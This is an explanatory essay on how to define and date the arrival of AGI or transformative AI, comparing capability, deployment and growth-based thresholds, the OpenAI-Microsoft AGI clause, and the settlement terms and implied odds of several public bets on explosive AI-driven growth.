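# When artificial general intelligence will change the world economy and the pace of science, and how to define the threshold

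## What exactly is being forecast?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match or exceed people across most cognitive work. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gives roughly this definition and warns that others exist. The term describes a system, but many forecasts that use it are about the year in which the economy starts to grow several times faster or scientific discovery speeds up. AI with effects on that scale has a separate name, transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, in a 2016 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, notes that transformative AI is therefore defined by its outcomes, while AGI is defined by the technology.

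Toner (2026), who writes on AI policy, advises anyone who predicts a sudden change after "AGI" to name the specific milestone that will trigger it and explain why. This is good advice, but even a well-chosen milestone leaves open how long the effect will take.

### Four dates

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory trains a system in 2028 that can keep any company's books as well as a qualified accountant. The laboratory's staff are sure of this, but almost nobody else knows. Companies cannot switch immediately, because their records sit in old software, the tax office must first agree to accept accounts prepared by a machine, and somebody has to be liable for mistakes. By 2034 half of all companies rely on the system, but most of them keep their accountants to check its work, so accountants' hours hardly fall at first. Then firms reorganise, and in 2038 national statistics show output per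 hour in business services rising clearly faster than before. The government also simplified the tax code in 2035, so economists spend some years arguing over which change caused the faster growth. By 2043, studies comparing early and late adopters have persuaded most of them that the system contributed more.

So the ability exists from 2028, it is widely used from 2034, its effect appears in the statistics from 2038, and people agree on the cause from 2043. A forecaster who named 2028 and another who named 2038 might have foreseen the same events.

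In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between when a capability exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. Language models drafted most of the report's text under human review. The report observes that computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast economic effects, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be correct.

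Agreement that AI caused the growth needs its own date, because growth can occur without its cause being clear. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others settled the terms of a *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter to the end of 2033 is at least 15 per cent above its highest level up to a year earlier. The terms don't require AI to have caused the growth, so MacAskill's side would win even if something else did. That is sensible for a bet, which somebody has to settle, but a historian would also need evidence of the cause.

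### Diffusion and general-purpose technologies

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from invention to ordinary use, and it takes up most of the time between a technology gaining an ability and that ability having a measured effect. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the process more finely. An invention is a new method, an innovation is a product that uses it, adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides illustrate the early steps with programming, where language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals who make simple apps with AI are the early adopters.

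Even "wide use" is ambiguous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Those figures are two years old and a poor guide to use today, but they show that the date of wide use can shift by years depending on whether forecasters count users or hours.

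Researchers in this field disagree sharply about how long diffusion will take. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* said that power plants, data centres and robotic factories take years to build, and that businesses need time to fit new tools into their work. Sarma and colleagues accept that such lags were long in the past but doubt that they must be long again, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable system might help to organise its own deployment. The user numbers are weak evidence because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues, a product can be available to everyone long before people change how they work. The possibility that AI will speed up its own deployment is more serious, because there is no record of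 an earlier technology doing so.

Economists often class AI with steam, electricity and computers as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that firms use across the economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), as summarised in *The Agentic Economy* (2026), saw such technologies as engines of growth whose effect depends on complementary inventions in other industries. *AI and the Economy* (2026) holds that AI already meets all the conditions. Perhaps it does, but we can infer little from the label about how large AI's effect will be or when it will come. The internet is also a general-purpose technology, yet it barely affected GDP, according to *AGI is not a milestone*, a companion essay by Narayanan and Kapoor.

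### What the statistics measure

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) *Glossary* defines gross domestic product (GDP) for the United States as the value of the final goods and services that the country produces. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. If a bakery sells the same loaves at twice the price, its contribution to real GDP doesn't change. GDP per person divides the total by the population, since a country can produce more simply by having more people.

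AI can raise GDP without yet making anyone more productive, because GDP includes investment. A new data centre adds to GDP during construction, before any system inside it has done useful work. Imported chips add nothing, because GDP counts only what the country itself produces.

Productivity statistics come closer to the effect of a technology. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists use its growth as a stand-in for technical progress. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, sets out the calculation, which in its simplest form is:

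TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

Suppose output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 4 per cent and hours by 1 per cent, and capital earns 40 per cent of income. TFP growth is then 3 − 1.6 − 0.6 = 0.8 per cent. Labour productivity grows by about 2 per cent, of which 0.8 points come from TFP and 1.2 points from giving each worker more equipment. A boom in AI equipment could therefore raise output per hour while TFP hardly changed.

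TFP growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contribution of inputs such as labor and capital. BLS lists new technology among its sources, along with better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms. A jump in TFP would be evidence that something had changed, but economists would still have to work out the cause.

### Levels and growth rates

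A technology can raise a country's output once or raise its growth rate permanently. Suppose AI raises output by 10 per cent over ten years. Annual growth would rise from 2 per cent to roughly 3 per cent for that decade and then fall back, leaving the country 10 per cent richer than it would have been without AI. If growth instead stayed at 3 per cent, the country would be 63 per cent richer after fifty years than if it had grown at 2 per cent. In the fifth year, growth would be about the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from the growth rate alone which one was happening.

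Growth compounds, so small differences in the annual rate lead to large differences in income over time. At 2 per cent a year, income doubles in about 35 years, because 1.02^35 is almost exactly 2. To double in 15 years, income must grow by 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7 per cent, a year. To rise tenfold in 15 years, it must grow by 10^(1/15) − 1, or 16.6 per cent, a year.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Income after 15 years (start = 1) |
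|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |

The top row shows growth at its familiar pace. The economist Charles I. Jones puts American growth at a stable 2 per cent or so a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of both electricity and computers (abstract reprinted in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*). At that pace, income rises about 19.5 times in 150 years. Growth in the Industrial Revolution was also slow compared with the lower rows. *AGI is not a milestone* puts it below 3 per cent a year on average, and argues that the miracle was that it continued for decades. Forecasting an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's is therefore very different from forecasting growth of 30 per cent a year.

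### Automation, bottlenecks and substitution

Automation means a machine takes over a task from a person. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that the main benefit of automation comes from replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines. They estimate that, within tasks, capital's productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's.

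A surveyor who spends four hours inspecting a house and four hours writing the report completes one house a day. If software writes the report almost instantly, the surveyor can inspect two houses a day, and output doubles. Making the software a thousand times faster doesn't raise output further, because each inspection still takes four hours. The inspection is a bottleneck, a task that limits total output because nobody can expand it as fast as the others. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links and gives the example of computers that invert matrices at great speed while people still decide which matrix to invert.

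The bottleneck on economic growth can change. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2024) describes land as the bottleneck of the agrarian economy and labour as the bottleneck of the industrial economy. He argues that AI and robots could make growth much faster by making labour reproducible, as factories made capital reproducible, and so removing the present limit.

How much a bottleneck limits output depends on how easily one input can replace another. Cheap software could keep raising the surveyor's output if house buyers accepted a long analysis of photographs and past sales in place of a visit, but not if they insisted on the visit. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Suppose the price of written analysis falls by 1 per cent relative to visits. With an elasticity of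 0.5, customers buy only 0.5 per cent more analysis per visit, and the share of their money that goes to visits rises. With an elasticity of 2, they buy 2 per cent more, and the share that goes to analysis rises. If the elasticity is below one, the number of visits sets a ceiling on output even when analysis is free and unlimited, but there is no such ceiling if it is above one.

Much of the disagreement over very fast growth is about this elasticity and how many tasks remain for people. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that standard growth models predict explosive growth once AI can replace labour in most or all tasks, and that many of the objections hold only if the elasticity is small.

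### Two thresholds

Faster economic growth and faster scientific discovery are separate thresholds, although people often expect them together. Economic growth could speed up without faster discovery if AI and cheap robots took over most existing work, such as driving, bookkeeping and bricklaying, using methods that engineers already understood. Firms could then add machine workers as fast as factories built them. Output might grow very quickly for years while scientific discovery continued at its old pace.

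Science could also speed up before the economy does. AI might prove theorems and identify promising drugs at many times the present rate while GDP kept growing at 2 per cent. Most theorems have no market price. A promising drug still has to go through trials on patients, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to keep slow, and then someone has to build the plant that makes it. In the longer run new ideas do contribute to production, so faster science could lead to faster economic growth, but the two have different bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews models that treat automating production and automating research as separate processes. In several of them, the research steps that are hard to improve limit how much AI can add to the supply of ideas.

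## Which thresholds have been proposed, and how high are they?

Most proposed thresholds concern the economy, not science. Some specify what work AI must be able to do, and others how much it must change the world.

### Thresholds of ability

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Despite the economic wording, a system could meet this definition before anybody used it. It is also unclear whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages. A system that did better work than a lawyer but cost ten times as much would seem to qualify.

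The set of valuable tasks also changes as machines take over some of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see this as a weakness of any threshold stated as a share of human tasks. They suggest that people have probably already automated more than 80 per cent of what they did in 1800.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had already dealt with both cost and the changing list. One of his tests is whether AI could, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, perform the tasks that in 2016 made up either most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of total world wages. These two measures can give very different answers. In a world of 60 farm workers who earn $5 a day and 40 office workers who earn $50, AI that could do all the office work would cover 40 per cent of jobs but 87 per cent of wages. If robots lag behind software,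 AI may therefore pass the wage test well before the jobs test.

Other definitions set a higher threshold. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the investor Vinod Khosla, whose threshold is AI that can do 80 per cent of the tasks in 80 per cent of jobs. That is 64 per cent of all tasks if every job has the same number. They also describe a "drop-in remote worker", which would do everything a person can do from a computer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) requires machines to perform every economically valuable task better than people can. The difference between automating half of all tasks and automating all of them may matter a great deal for growth, because the remaining tasks can be bottlenecks.

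*The Economics of p(doom)* uses "transformative AI" for a level of capability, although Karnofsky introduced the term for AI with a certain effect. Economists use it in both ways. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recall asking speakers at a September 2025 conference to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, coined the phrase to describe millions of systems that match or exceed the world's brightest people in nearly every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times as fast. His description doesn't include a growth rate. The meaning of a forecast such as "transformative AI by 2035" therefore depends on which definition the forecaster had in mind.

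### A definition with money attached

For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, depended on the meaning of AGI. According to the blog monkfrom.earth, under the 2019 terms Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI. The contract switched to a financial threshold in December 2024, according to the blog, and press reports at the time put the figure at about $100 billion in profits.

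This is a low threshold for changing the world economy. World output exceeds $100 trillion a year, so even if OpenAI earned the whole sum in a single year, it would be less than a thousandth of the total. Accountants can check profit, but it is a poor guide to ability. If five companies had equally capable systems, competition might leave none of them with much profit, while a company with a weaker system and no rivals could reach the threshold easily.

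The companies then changed the arrangement twice. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if the panel verified AGI sooner. According to the programmer Simon Willison's history of the clause, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

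In April 2026 the companies dropped the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but no longer exclusively, and that OpenAI keeps paying it a share of revenue until 2030. These payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in the words quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2026). Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer an expert panel or any formal duty on OpenAI to announce AGI.

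OpenAI and Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake, thus chose calendar dates over a definition. They had other motives too, and Exame mentions OpenAI's wish to sell through rival cloud providers and prepare for a stock market listing. But Exame also counts it as a gain for Microsoft that it no longer depends on an abstract definition that would be hard to prove. OpenAI's *Our principles*, from 2026, still gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

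### Comparisons with the Industrial Revolution

Karnofsky's better-known definition requires a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution but gives no number. He calls it rough, and he wrote a longer list of conditions to make it more precise, including the test of jobs and wages. AI also qualifies if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that people eventually credit with such a transition, or if an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself becomes the main driver of one. Karnofsky expects that AI meeting any of these conditions would quite probably meet the rough definition too, but neither definition strictly implies the other.

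Many readers underestimated the scale of change he meant. Luke Muehlhauser, in a later note for Open Philanthropy, blames this partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions, which brought electricity and computers.

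Muehlhauser allows the full effect of AI to arrive after the forecast period, as long as developments within that period have more or less "locked in" the effect. He compares this to the Industrial Revolution, whose eventual effect may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, though most of it came later.

The proviso makes a forecast much harder to test. Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI at least a 10 per cent chance by 2036. If lock-in is enough, transformative AI could have arrived by then even if economic growth were still ordinary. The forecast would be very hard to prove wrong for decades afterwards, because a sceptic would have to show that no great change was already on its way. Nobody in 1810 could have predicted the future of industry from the growth rate, and even now Muehlhauser says only that it "may" have been settled by then. Lock-in is therefore nearly useless as an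 observable threshold, though it is a reasonable thing to worry about.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, thought that people were using "transformative" for changes of very different sizes, so they divided it into three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI affects most important aspects of society, as electricity did, and a key sign would be a widespread rise in productivity. "Radically transformative" AI changes the main measures of human progress as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. At every level, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. Electricity therefore counts as transformative by their definition but falls short of what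 Karnofsky and Muehlhauser had in mind.

More recent definitions often add a condition about speed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) describes a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution "but with far greater speed and scope". A 2026 statement organised by economists, partly reprinted in Forbes (2026), warns of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution over a vastly shorter time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include a much shorter period in their summary of Karnofsky's definition, but his original wording has no such condition.

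The historical comparison implies a high growth rate only if the change happens faster than it did before. America's income rose 19.5-fold in 150 years by growing 2 per cent a year. The same increase in 30 years would need growth of 19.5^(1/30) − 1, or 10.4 per cent a year, and in 15 years it would need 22 per cent. Two people who both expect "another Industrial Revolution" could therefore differ tenfold in the growth rate they expect because one of them assumes, without saying so, that it will happen in much less time.

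### Thresholds stated as growth rates

In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI by analogy with the Industrial Revolution, as software that would speed up world economic growth tenfold if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. Growth rose about tenfold across the Industrial Revolution, from very roughly 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 to 1 per cent after 1850. Another tenfold rise, from a starting rate of 2 to 3 per cent, would mean growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, used the upper figure of 30 per cent as his threshold for explosive growth.

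These figures depend heavily on the choice of a tenfold multiple. If the important feature of the Industrial Revolution was instead that growth rose by a percentage point, the threshold would be growth of 3 or 4 per cent. We can't tell from history alone which comparison is right. *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similar range with a different argument. It argues that under full automation, output growth could approach the growth rate of computing power, which it estimates at 20 to 30 per cent a year.

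Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) propose a lower threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology and business blogger, they define transformative AI as AI that increases TFP growth by at least three to five times the historical average. The minimum is unclear because it is given as a range, and because an increase "by" three times the average could strictly mean growth at four times the average. The natural reading is that TFP must grow at least three times as fast as its historical average. In their 2024 draft, the same economists listed rival thresholds without choosing one, and doubted that any single indicator would have a value that sharply marked the boundary.

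Converting this into output growth takes an assumption about capital. Over long periods capital tends to grow about as fast as output. Putting that into the formula for TFP growth gives:

growth of output per hour = TFP growth ÷ labour's share of income

If TFP has historically grown by 1 per cent a year and labour earns 60 per cent of income, output per hour grows by 1.7 per cent a year. If TFP growth rose to between 3 and 5 per cent, output per hour would grow by 5 to 8.3 per cent a year once capital had caught up. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, though far below 30 per cent. Economists are already debating the causes of a much smaller recent rise in annual productivity growth, from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent, which Chad Syverson discusses for the Economic Innovation Group (2026).

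In a 2025 interview, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the real benchmark for AI was 10 per cent growth in the world economy, a figure between these extremes. He did not derive it from a model.

The table puts the main proposals side by side. The TFP row uses the assumptions above.

| Threshold | Growth per year | Time to double | Not specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work | None | None | Cost, date of the list of work, actual use |
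| Reported Microsoft and OpenAI clause: about $100 billion in profits | None | None | What the system can do |
| Karnofsky: AI can do tasks worth over half of world wages in 2016 | None | None | Actual use |
| Karnofsky: comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | 2% if spread over 150 years, 22% if over 15 | 35 or 3.5 years | Duration, region |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, middle level: comparable to electricity | No number | None | Size of the rise, duration, region |
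| Brynjolfsson and colleagues: TFP growth three to five times its average | 5 to 8.3% in output per hour | 14 to 9 years | Duration, region |
| Nadella: rapid world growth | 10% | 7.3 years | Duration, cause |
| Cotra: tenfold faster world growth | 20 to 30% | 3.8 to 2.6 years | Duration |
| Davidson: explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years | Duration, cause |

### Three cases from history

A threshold for the future should also give sensible results when applied to the past. The British Industrial Revolution is the model for most of these definitions, yet it would not meet the highest of them. Britain's growth averaged less than 3 per cent a year and never came near 10 or 30 per cent. Thresholds stated as multiples of earlier growth fit this case better, because growth before industrialisation was so slow that a small rise in percentage points was a large multiple. They also become more demanding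 as growth rises, since a tenfold increase from 0.1 per cent is 1 per cent, while a tenfold increase from 3 per cent is 30 per cent.

American electrification would fail every growth threshold in the table if we judged it by the long-run trend, because income per person kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. Electricity may still have been essential to that growth, which might have slowed without it. A test that looks only for acceleration can't detect a technology that keeps growth going after older sources have run out. If AI turns out to do the same for the coming decades, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone could call it transformative and Cotra could not. (Electrification also took decades to show up in productivity at all.)

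China's growth shows why a definition should specify both region and cause. Its economy grew by roughly 9 per cent a year for three decades after the reforms of 1978, enough to multiply output thirteenfold, and by more than 10 per cent in many of those years. China achieved this largely by moving people out of farming, building factories and adopting methods that richer countries already used. If 10 per cent growth in any single country counted as a technological revolution, China would have met the threshold repeatedly, though the world as a whole would not have, because growth elsewhere was much slower.

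A growth threshold needs to specify a minimum period as well as a rate and a region. If the world economy grew by 30 per cent a year for two years and then returned to its normal rate, it would pass Davidson's mark and end up 69 per cent larger. China's economy grew thirteenfold without ever reaching that mark, and most people would say that China had changed more.

### Are effects the right thing to define?

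The main argument for defining the threshold by AI's effects is that most people care about the date because of those effects. A finance minister planning pensions needs to know when output will grow faster, and knowing whether a machine "really" has general intelligence helps little with that. Karnofsky wanted to set aside debates such as whether AI would have human-like consciousness, and to include systems that fall well short of human abilities in most areas but speed up an important branch of science.

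It is also harder for an interested party to declare that a threshold based on economic effects has been met, because AI companies don't compile the national accounts. OpenAI's board once had the power to announce AGI, with a great deal of money depending on its decision. People already disagree about whether AI has met thresholds based on ability. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that some prominent writers think AGI is here, while its transformative economic effects are still to come.

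Critics reply that an effect can be visible too late to be useful. By the time statisticians record growth of 20 per cent, millions of people may have lost their jobs, and it will be too late to regulate the systems before their release. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that radically transformative AI might arrive without passing through the lower levels, so a smaller change might not come first as a warning. One answer is to watch many indicators together, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose a long list that includes the share of tasks AI can do, wages, energy prices and interest rates. That seems right for policy, but people who need an early date will then have to rely on measures of ability and expectation, and the definition by effect will mainly be useful for checking those measures afterwards.

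A second objection is that economic effects may come long after the invention that makes them possible. Suppose AI could do most work in 2030 but governments forbade it in medicine, law and transport until 2050. Growth might stay low for twenty years, and a definition by effect would put the threshold at the later date, although the decisive invention came in 2030. Even without such bans, physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit the pace of innovation, according to a chapter by Benjamin Jones that Agrawal and colleagues summarise.

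Cotra's condition about profitable use is meant to solve this problem by considering how fast the economy would grow if people used the software wherever it was profitable. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly define their levels by the "potential" for change. But national accounts don't record hypothetical growth, so economists would have to estimate it with a model, and those who disagree about bottlenecks will disagree about whether the threshold has already passed. There is also a case for using actual growth, so that slow adoption postpones the threshold. If a society keeps a technology out of most workplaces for twenty years, the technology has not yet transformed its economy, even if it could have.

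The objection that seems hardest to answer is that AI's most important effects may not be on output. AI might help a small group seize power, or make it much easier for a government to suppress dissent, while GDP grew by 2 per cent a year. Output would fall in a war fought with AI weapons or a catastrophe caused by AI systems. None of these outcomes would count as transformative under a definition that required 30 per cent growth, though the change could be the largest in human history. Nuclear weapons are a milder precedent, since they permanently altered relations between the great powers without being a major source of economic growth.

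Karnofsky's original definition avoids this problem because it covers any transition of sufficient importance, and his list includes surveillance and weapons. Muehlhauser's use of six measures rather than GDP alone also helps. But someone must then judge how much a loss of political freedom counts against a gain in income. It is better for economic forecasts to keep the growth threshold and state that it covers only output. A government worried about catastrophe or a seizure of power needs a separate threshold for each, and should not take slow growth as reassurance about either.

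## How can a threshold be written so that a forecast can be settled?

Every forecast of fast growth needs a resolution criterion, a written rule for deciding whether it came true. "AI will make growth explode by 2033" has none, so two people could look at the same statistics in 2034 and disagree about whether the forecast was right. People who bet money have a strong reason to write the rule carefully.

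### The terms of the August 2026 bet

MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 between them on very fast American growth by the end of 2033, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets the threshold at a rise in real GDP per person to at least 15 per cent above its previous peak, defined as the highest quarterly figure up to a year earlier.

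The parties agreed to use one official series, the quarterly figures for real GDP per person in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product per capita*. Otherwise each side could choose whichever statistic suited it. For example, Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, while gross domestic income, which measures the same economy by what people and firms earn, grew by 2.6 per cent. In the agreed series, output per person rose by 2.6 per cent, from $65,799 at the end of 2022 to $67,513 a year later. A rise of 15 per cent would have taken it to $75,669.

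The rule compares levels a year or more apart because BEA usually quotes a quarter's growth as if the same pace lasted all year. Growth of 3.6 per cent in one quarter becomes 15 per cent at an annual rate. Until February 2019, a single quarter of growth above 13.4 per cent at an annual rate was enough for a "yes" on a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Manifold's *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high*, a copy on a site where people trade play money on forecasts, records the change. The old wording would have counted the summer of 2020 as a growth record, because American output rose at an annual rate of more than 30 per cent as businesses reopened, even though it was still below its level before the pandemic.

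Comparing output with its previous peak also excludes slower recoveries from recession. The table shows two invented series, in dollars per person after inflation.

| | Boom | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter before 2031 | 79,000 | 80,000 |
| First quarter of 2031 | 80,000 | 70,000 |
| First quarter of 2032 | 92,600 | 82,000 |
| Rise over the year | 15.8% | 17.1% |
| Rise over the previous peak | 15.8% | 2.5% |
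| Meets the criterion? | Yes | No |

Output grows faster over the year in the recovery, but most of that growth only replaces what the recession destroyed.

Under another clause, only human beings count as population. Without this rule, statisticians could add 350 million AI workers to a US population of 350 million. Measured output per person would then halve, and MacAskill's side could lose during a boom.

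The parties also had to decide which version of the figures to use, because BEA normally publishes three estimates for each quarter. Its first two estimates of growth for the second quarter of 2026 were 1.5 per cent, and its third was 2.2 per cent. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that BEA then raised its third-quarter estimate from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent, largely because of new data on software prices. These are annual rates, so the third-quarter revision changed the level of GDP by only about 0.2 per cent, but that could decide a close bet. The parties therefore rely on the third estimate if a release shows a rise of between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent.

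Once the bet is settled, later revisions can't reopen it, which slightly favours MacAskill's side. His side would win with a first estimate of 16 per cent even if BEA later cut it to 14. It would also win if BEA raised an estimate of 14 per cent to 16 before the deadline.

BEA may not always publish a third estimate. It cancelled its first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 because of a government shutdown and planned to release only two, according to NDTV Profit's *US GDP Grows 4.3% In Third Quarter, Fastest In Two Years* (2025). Under the terms, a neutral arbiter whom the parties have yet to choose will decide disputed or ambiguous cases, including what happens if the series ends.

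These clauses make the result easier to settle, but they don't make 15 per cent the right threshold. MacAskill's side would lose even if American income per person grew by 12 per cent a year for seven years, which would more than double it.

### What the odds reveal about belief

Moll and Ho put up $4 for every $1 from the other side. In MacAskill's own part of the bet, he stands to win $40,000 or lose $10,000. If p is the probability of fast growth, he breaks even when:

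40,000 × p = 10,000 × (1 − p), so p = 10,000 ÷ 50,000 = 20 per cent

Moll breaks even at the same probability. If both care only about expected winnings, MacAskill should put the chance above 20 per cent and Moll should put it below. The bet doesn't show how far their estimates are from 20 per cent. MacAskill would accept it if he put the chance at 60 per cent, expecting to gain $20,000, and Moll would accept it if he put the chance at 2 per cent, expecting to gain $9,000. Moll's own figure is probably far below 20 per cent, since Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call even 10 per cent growth extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

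The break-even point also depends on what the money will be worth to the winner. An extra dollar usually matters less to people who have become richer. If a dollar won in a boom is worth half as much to MacAskill's side as a dollar lost without one, the break-even probability rises from 20 to 33 per cent. Half is a steep discount, though. If people are 15 per cent richer and the value of a dollar falls in proportion, the figure is only 22 per cent. Somebody who had just lost a job to AI might value the winnings more in a boom, which would push it below 20. (MacAskill wouldn't receive the money himself. If he wins, Moll will pay it to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so what matters to him is how much good such a charity could still do by then.)

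The date of payment matters as well. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that people who expect to be very rich next year have no reason to save today, so they would want a high rate of interest to wait for their money. The economist Bryan Caplan described on Econlib (2017) a bet he had made with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2030 if the world has not ended. If we ignore interest, Yudkowsky breaks even at a 50 per cent chance of doom. But doubling money in 13 years takes a return of 5.5 per cent a year after inflation, so for somebody who would otherwise borrow at that rate, the bet is fair even if the chance of doom is zero. Caplan regarded it mainly as a bet on real interest rates.

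Yudkowsky already has his $100, but no third party is holding the stakes of the 2026 bet, so MacAskill's side has to trust Moll and Ho to pay. The amounts rise with consumer prices, which protects the winners from inflation, but a loser could still die or go bankrupt before paying. If MacAskill's side expected to collect only 80 per cent of the time when it won, but to pay in full whenever it lost, its break-even probability would rise to 24 per cent.

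Only five people agreed to these odds, after a short discussion on X. In a large market, people who think a price is wrong can keep trading until it moves. The economist Alex Tabarrok says in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he would side with Moll, but his opinion doesn't affect the odds. Twenty per cent is therefore a poor estimate of what economists or AI researchers believe, and even of what the five participants believe.

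### World output and energy

Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to speed up growth greatly, bet against a sceptic, Ted Sanders, in 2023, also at 4 to 1. Caplan quotes the terms in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if, in any year before 2043, either the world's real output or its use of primary energy exceeds 130 per cent of its previous yearly peak. (Primary energy is the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion into electricity.) *Explosive growth from AI automation* uses the same threshold for output.

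This is a much harder test than the American one, though it allows nine more years. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so 15 per cent growth there would add only about 4 per cent to the world total. MacAskill could therefore easily win his bet while Barnett lost.

An advantage of using energy is that statisticians count it in physical units, so they don't need to correct for prices. Energy use would also reveal factories full of machines that the national accounts had missed. But better software can raise output with little extra energy, and wasteful data centres can use a lot of energy while producing little. Forecasters seem to consider the energy threshold harder to reach. In Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020), the median date for output is 2055, while the median on a related question about energy, which had only 40 forecasters,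 is 2073. The second condition therefore probably adds little to Barnett's chances.

Barnett and Sanders also allowed for each dollar mattering less in a boom. The loser pays in shares of a fund that tracks the American stock market. Sanders would pay shares worth $4,000 at July 2023 prices, and Barnett would pay shares worth $1,000. If the fund rises tenfold with fast growth and threefold without it, Barnett either wins $40,000 or loses $3,000, so in dollars he breaks even if the probability of fast growth is 7 per cent. The larger prize compensates him for the lower value of each dollar to him. Caplan gives this reason for using shares in his own bet with Barnett, which covers output but not energy.

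Caplan defends his side by asking how world output could "more than double in a year" when building permits take a decade. The terms require a rise of only 30 per cent. He may have been exaggerating, but "exceeds 130 per cent of the peak" is easy to misread as growth of 130 per cent. Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* uses the same output threshold and also ends before 2043. It prevents this mistake with an example in which the peak is $100 trillion and output in the following year must exceed $130 trillion.

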